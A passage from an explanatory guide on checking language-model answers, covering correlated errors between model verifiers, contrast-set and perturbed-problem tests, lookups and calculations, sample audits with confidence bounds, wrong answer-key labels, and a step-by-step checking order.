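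A second model can also reject correct work. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that prompts tuned to find mistakes led small models to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

### When models share errors

Agreement between two models is weak evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies.

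This 60% is consistent with Tan and colleagues' 9.6% because the two percentages have different denominators. Suppose the first model makes 100 stable errors, and the second model gets 75 of those questions right. If the second model repeats the first model's answer on 60% of the remaining 25, it repeats 15 of the 100 errors. Tan and colleagues also used open-ended questions, which allow more wrong answers than multiple-choice questions, and counted an error as shared only if both models made it consistently.

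The important figure for a reviewer is the share of the first model's stable errors that the second model repeats. For example, 50 of 1,000 stable answers might be wrong, and the second model might give the same answer as the first on 90% of the 950 that are right.

| Stable errors the second model repeats | Wrong answers where the models agree | Wrong answers where they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 45 of 140 (32%) |
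| 50% | 25 of 880 (2.8%) | 25 of 120 (21%) |

Agreement reduces the error rate from 5% to 0.6% in the first case but only to 2.8% in the second, though disagreement is a useful warning in both.

Accurate models agree often just because they are usually right, so a fair measure of shared errors has to correct for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from the agreement expected of independent models with the same accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$, and compare it with the observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

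$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

On questions with two options, independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 91% of the time, $\kappa$ is the excess agreement, 0.09, divided by the largest possible excess, 0.18, which gives 0.5. The published version of $\kappa$ uses the models' probabilities for each option instead of only their final choices. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

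Models that grade answers also favour models similar to themselves. Without reference answers, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

The newest models have not escaped the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors, $\bar\rho$, was 0.56. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

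$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}=\frac{3}{1+2\times0.56}\approx1.4.$$

Frontier models and smaller open models shared far fewer errors, with an average correlation of 0.07. But the open models were right only about two thirds of the time. A majority vote of six frontier and five open models was right 91.5% of the time, while the three frontier models from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves. A verifier therefore has to be accurate as well as independent.

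Models agree partly because some questions have a wrong option that nearly every model picks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated this effect for each question from the answers of other models and subtracted it. The pairs of models with the most similar writing still scored 0.167, and the least similar pairs scored 0.086, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Choosing a verifier that writes very differently from the model it checks may therefore reduce shared errors, but it does not eliminate them.

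Adding more models does not necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

Shared errors may be rarer in mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) found that four models from different companies all gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of the competition mathematics problems in MATH-500, compared with 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. The MMLU-Pro figure is doubtful because the panel's majority answer was right on only 46% of those questions. That is surprisingly low for such models and suggests a fault in the prompts or in how the program read their answers.

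### Questions whose right answer must change

A reviewer can also change the question so that the right answer changes, then check whether the model's answer changes with it. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gave language tests of this kind a standard form. A contrast set contains small edits of one test item that usually change the right answer. If a caption correctly describes a picture of two dogs, for example, replacing "dogs" with "cats" makes it false. A model passes only if it answers every version in the set correctly, so it can't pass by repeating one answer. Contrast sets test for the same fault as invariance-based adversarial examples.

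Gardner and colleagues had experts write contrast sets, which are edited versions of test items, for ten datasets. Models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. For many of the datasets, writing about 1,000 items took roughly one person-week. The experts wrote the edits by hand because a program usually has to be able to do the task already to reliably make edits that change the right answer.

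*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to 279 difficult mathematics problems, using two altered versions of each problem, each with a new answer. The original method still solves the simple version but not the hard one. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by four of the 18 models tested, all released by early 2025.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
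|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The hard versions are more difficult than the original problems, so not every new error comes from repeating an old solution. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to such repetition. A model can also carry over the old method and still get a different number. For most of the models, less than 10% of the errors on the hard versions exactly matched the original problem's answer. Checking only whether the answer changed would therefore miss most of the errors. A reviewer should also work out what the new answer should be, or at least whether it should be larger or smaller.

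One of their problems shows how the test works. Ten people sit around a table, and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations in a specific order. What is the probability that the second presenter sits next to both the first and the third? Suppose a model answers 1/12 in every sample. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes gave this answer, but it got the problem right in half of 20 runs, so its answer was not stable.)

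The reviewer removes the condition about order and asks only for the probability that the three people sit in consecutive seats. More outcomes now count as successes, so the probability must rise. If the model still answers 1/12, at least one of its two answers is wrong. The reviewer can conclude this without solving either problem and without knowing whether the model memorised a solution or misread the question.

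Counting shows which answer is wrong. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and ten of those groups sit in consecutive seats, so 1/12 is right for the easier question. Each group can present in six orders, and only two of those orders put the middle person second, so the answer to the original question is a third of 1/12, or 1/36.

The altered question should go into a new conversation. Huang and colleagues found that showing a model the original problem and its solution helped it solve some of the hard versions but misled it on others it had previously solved.

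A model can pass this test and still be wrong about the original question. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia will probably still name Wellington correctly when asked about New Zealand, so the reviewer would not detect the first error. The test works best on problems with a structure the reviewer can change, such as calculations, logical arguments and questions about a supplied text.

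### Documents, calculations and experiments

The most direct way to check an isolated fact is to look it up. An Australian government website, for example, would quickly settle the question about the capital. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes errors in which a model strongly favours an incorrect association. Because the model can be confident and consistent about such an error, the paper recommends comparing the answer with external evidence instead of measuring the model's uncertainty.

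Documents can be wrong, out of date or about a slightly different question. A page that correctly named an office holder last year may be wrong today. Ten web pages that copied a claim from one source are no stronger evidence than that source alone, and a popular misconception will appear on many pages. A language model used to find and summarise a document can also summarise it incorrectly, so the reviewer should read the relevant passage.

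A calculation can check an answer without relying on anyone's memory. Huang and colleagues did not let the models run programs because a simple search program could solve many of their problems. For the round-table problem, a program can list all 720 ordered choices of three people and count the 20 that satisfy the condition.

The program may correctly answer the wrong question, especially if the same model writes both the answer and the program. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured a related problem by having models translate programming tasks into precise logical specifications. When two translations into the same formal language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning about 25% of the time on one set of tasks and 10% on another. Using two different formal languages reduced these figures only to 22% and 6%.

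Trying the program on a case small enough to solve by hand can expose such a misunderstanding. With four people at the table, any three of them sit in consecutive seats, so the probability that the middle one presents second is 1/3, and a program that outputs 1 doesn't account for the order in which they present.

If no record or calculation gives the answer, someone has to make a new observation. For the photograph that could show a cat or the back of a dog, a second photograph from the front may be enough. A claim about a new drug may require a clinical trial.

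### Auditing stable answers

When a system produces thousands of answers a day, nobody can check them all, but a reviewer can estimate how often its stable answers are wrong by checking a random sample of them with a reliable method.

Suppose the reviewer checks 300 answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $e$, the probability of this result is $(1-e)^{300}$. An error rate of 1% would produce it only 4.9% of the time, and higher rates would produce it even less often. Setting the probability to 5% gives the upper limit of the error rate at 95% confidence:

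$$e=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.0099.$$

The error rate is therefore below about 1%. One error among the 300 answers would raise this limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require checking about 3,000 answers without finding an error. At five minutes per answer, that would take 250 hours, compared with 25 hours for 300 answers.

A limit of 1% still allows up to 100 errors among 10,000 stable answers, and the audit does not show which ones. The limit also applies only to the kind of answers that the reviewer sampled. If ten of the 300 sampled answers concerned rare diseases, the limit for that group is about 26%. A reviewer who cares about a particular group therefore needs a separate sample from it.

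The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If they notice only 80%, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.2%. A language model is a riskier checker because it may miss the errors it shares with the model under review. Tan and colleagues' grader almost always agreed with people, but it had a reference answer for each question. When a grader has no reference answers, Kim and colleagues recommend measuring its errors on examples with trusted labels, as do Hossain and colleagues.

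### When the label is wrong

An error in a test's answer key can make a correct answer look like a stable error, because the model consistently gives the right answer and the test marks it wrong.

Correct answers marked wrong because of bad labels make up a larger share of apparent errors as models improve. Suppose a model gives stable answers to 1,000 test questions, and 1% of the labels are wrong. If the model is actually wrong on 20 questions, it will appear to make about 30 errors, a third of which are correct answers. If a better model is wrong on only five, about two thirds of its apparent errors are correct answers. A wrong label can also hide a stable error if it reflects the same misconception as the model's answer.

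Label errors can also inflate estimates of how many errors models share. If the answer key is wrong, models that give the true answer all seem to make the same mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this explanation on estimation questions, where different models tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible label errors, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so faulty labels were not the main cause of the shared errors in that test.

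Wrong labels may matter more for very accurate models. Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of the labels for a group of ten open-weight judges, and the error correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time. A frontier judge with 92% accuracy disagrees with about 32 of 400 labels, so ten wrong labels could account for almost a third of its apparent errors. Some of the correlation of 0.56 between frontier models could therefore come from wrong labels. Rechecking the items on which all three models disagreed with the label would show how much.

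A reviewer should check each apparent stable error against a second source before counting it as an error. They should also recheck a random sample of the answers that match their labels, because correcting labels only where the model disagrees with them can make the model look more accurate than it is.

### An order for checking one answer

A reviewer can usually save time by starting with the cheapest check that could settle the question.

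1. Write down exactly what the question asks, including any relevant date, and what a wrong answer would cost. If a recent audit of similar stable answers found a low enough error rate for that cost, accept the answer.
2. Otherwise, look for a direct check that takes a few minutes, such as a calculation or a primary document. If it clearly confirms or contradicts the answer, stop there.
3. If no quick check exists and the question has a structure that can be changed, alter it so that the right answer must change in a known way. Ask the altered question in a new conversation. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, so go to step 5.
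4. Put the original question to a model from another developer that is at least as accurate on the subject. Don't show it the first answer, since Xu and colleagues found that wrong answers from other agents can sway a model. If the models disagree, go to step 5. If they agree, accept the answer only if a mistake would be cheap or if labelled examples show that the second model rarely repeats the first one's stable errors.
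5. Consult an expert or an independent source, or make a new observation. If none is available, treat the answer as unverified, however stable it is.
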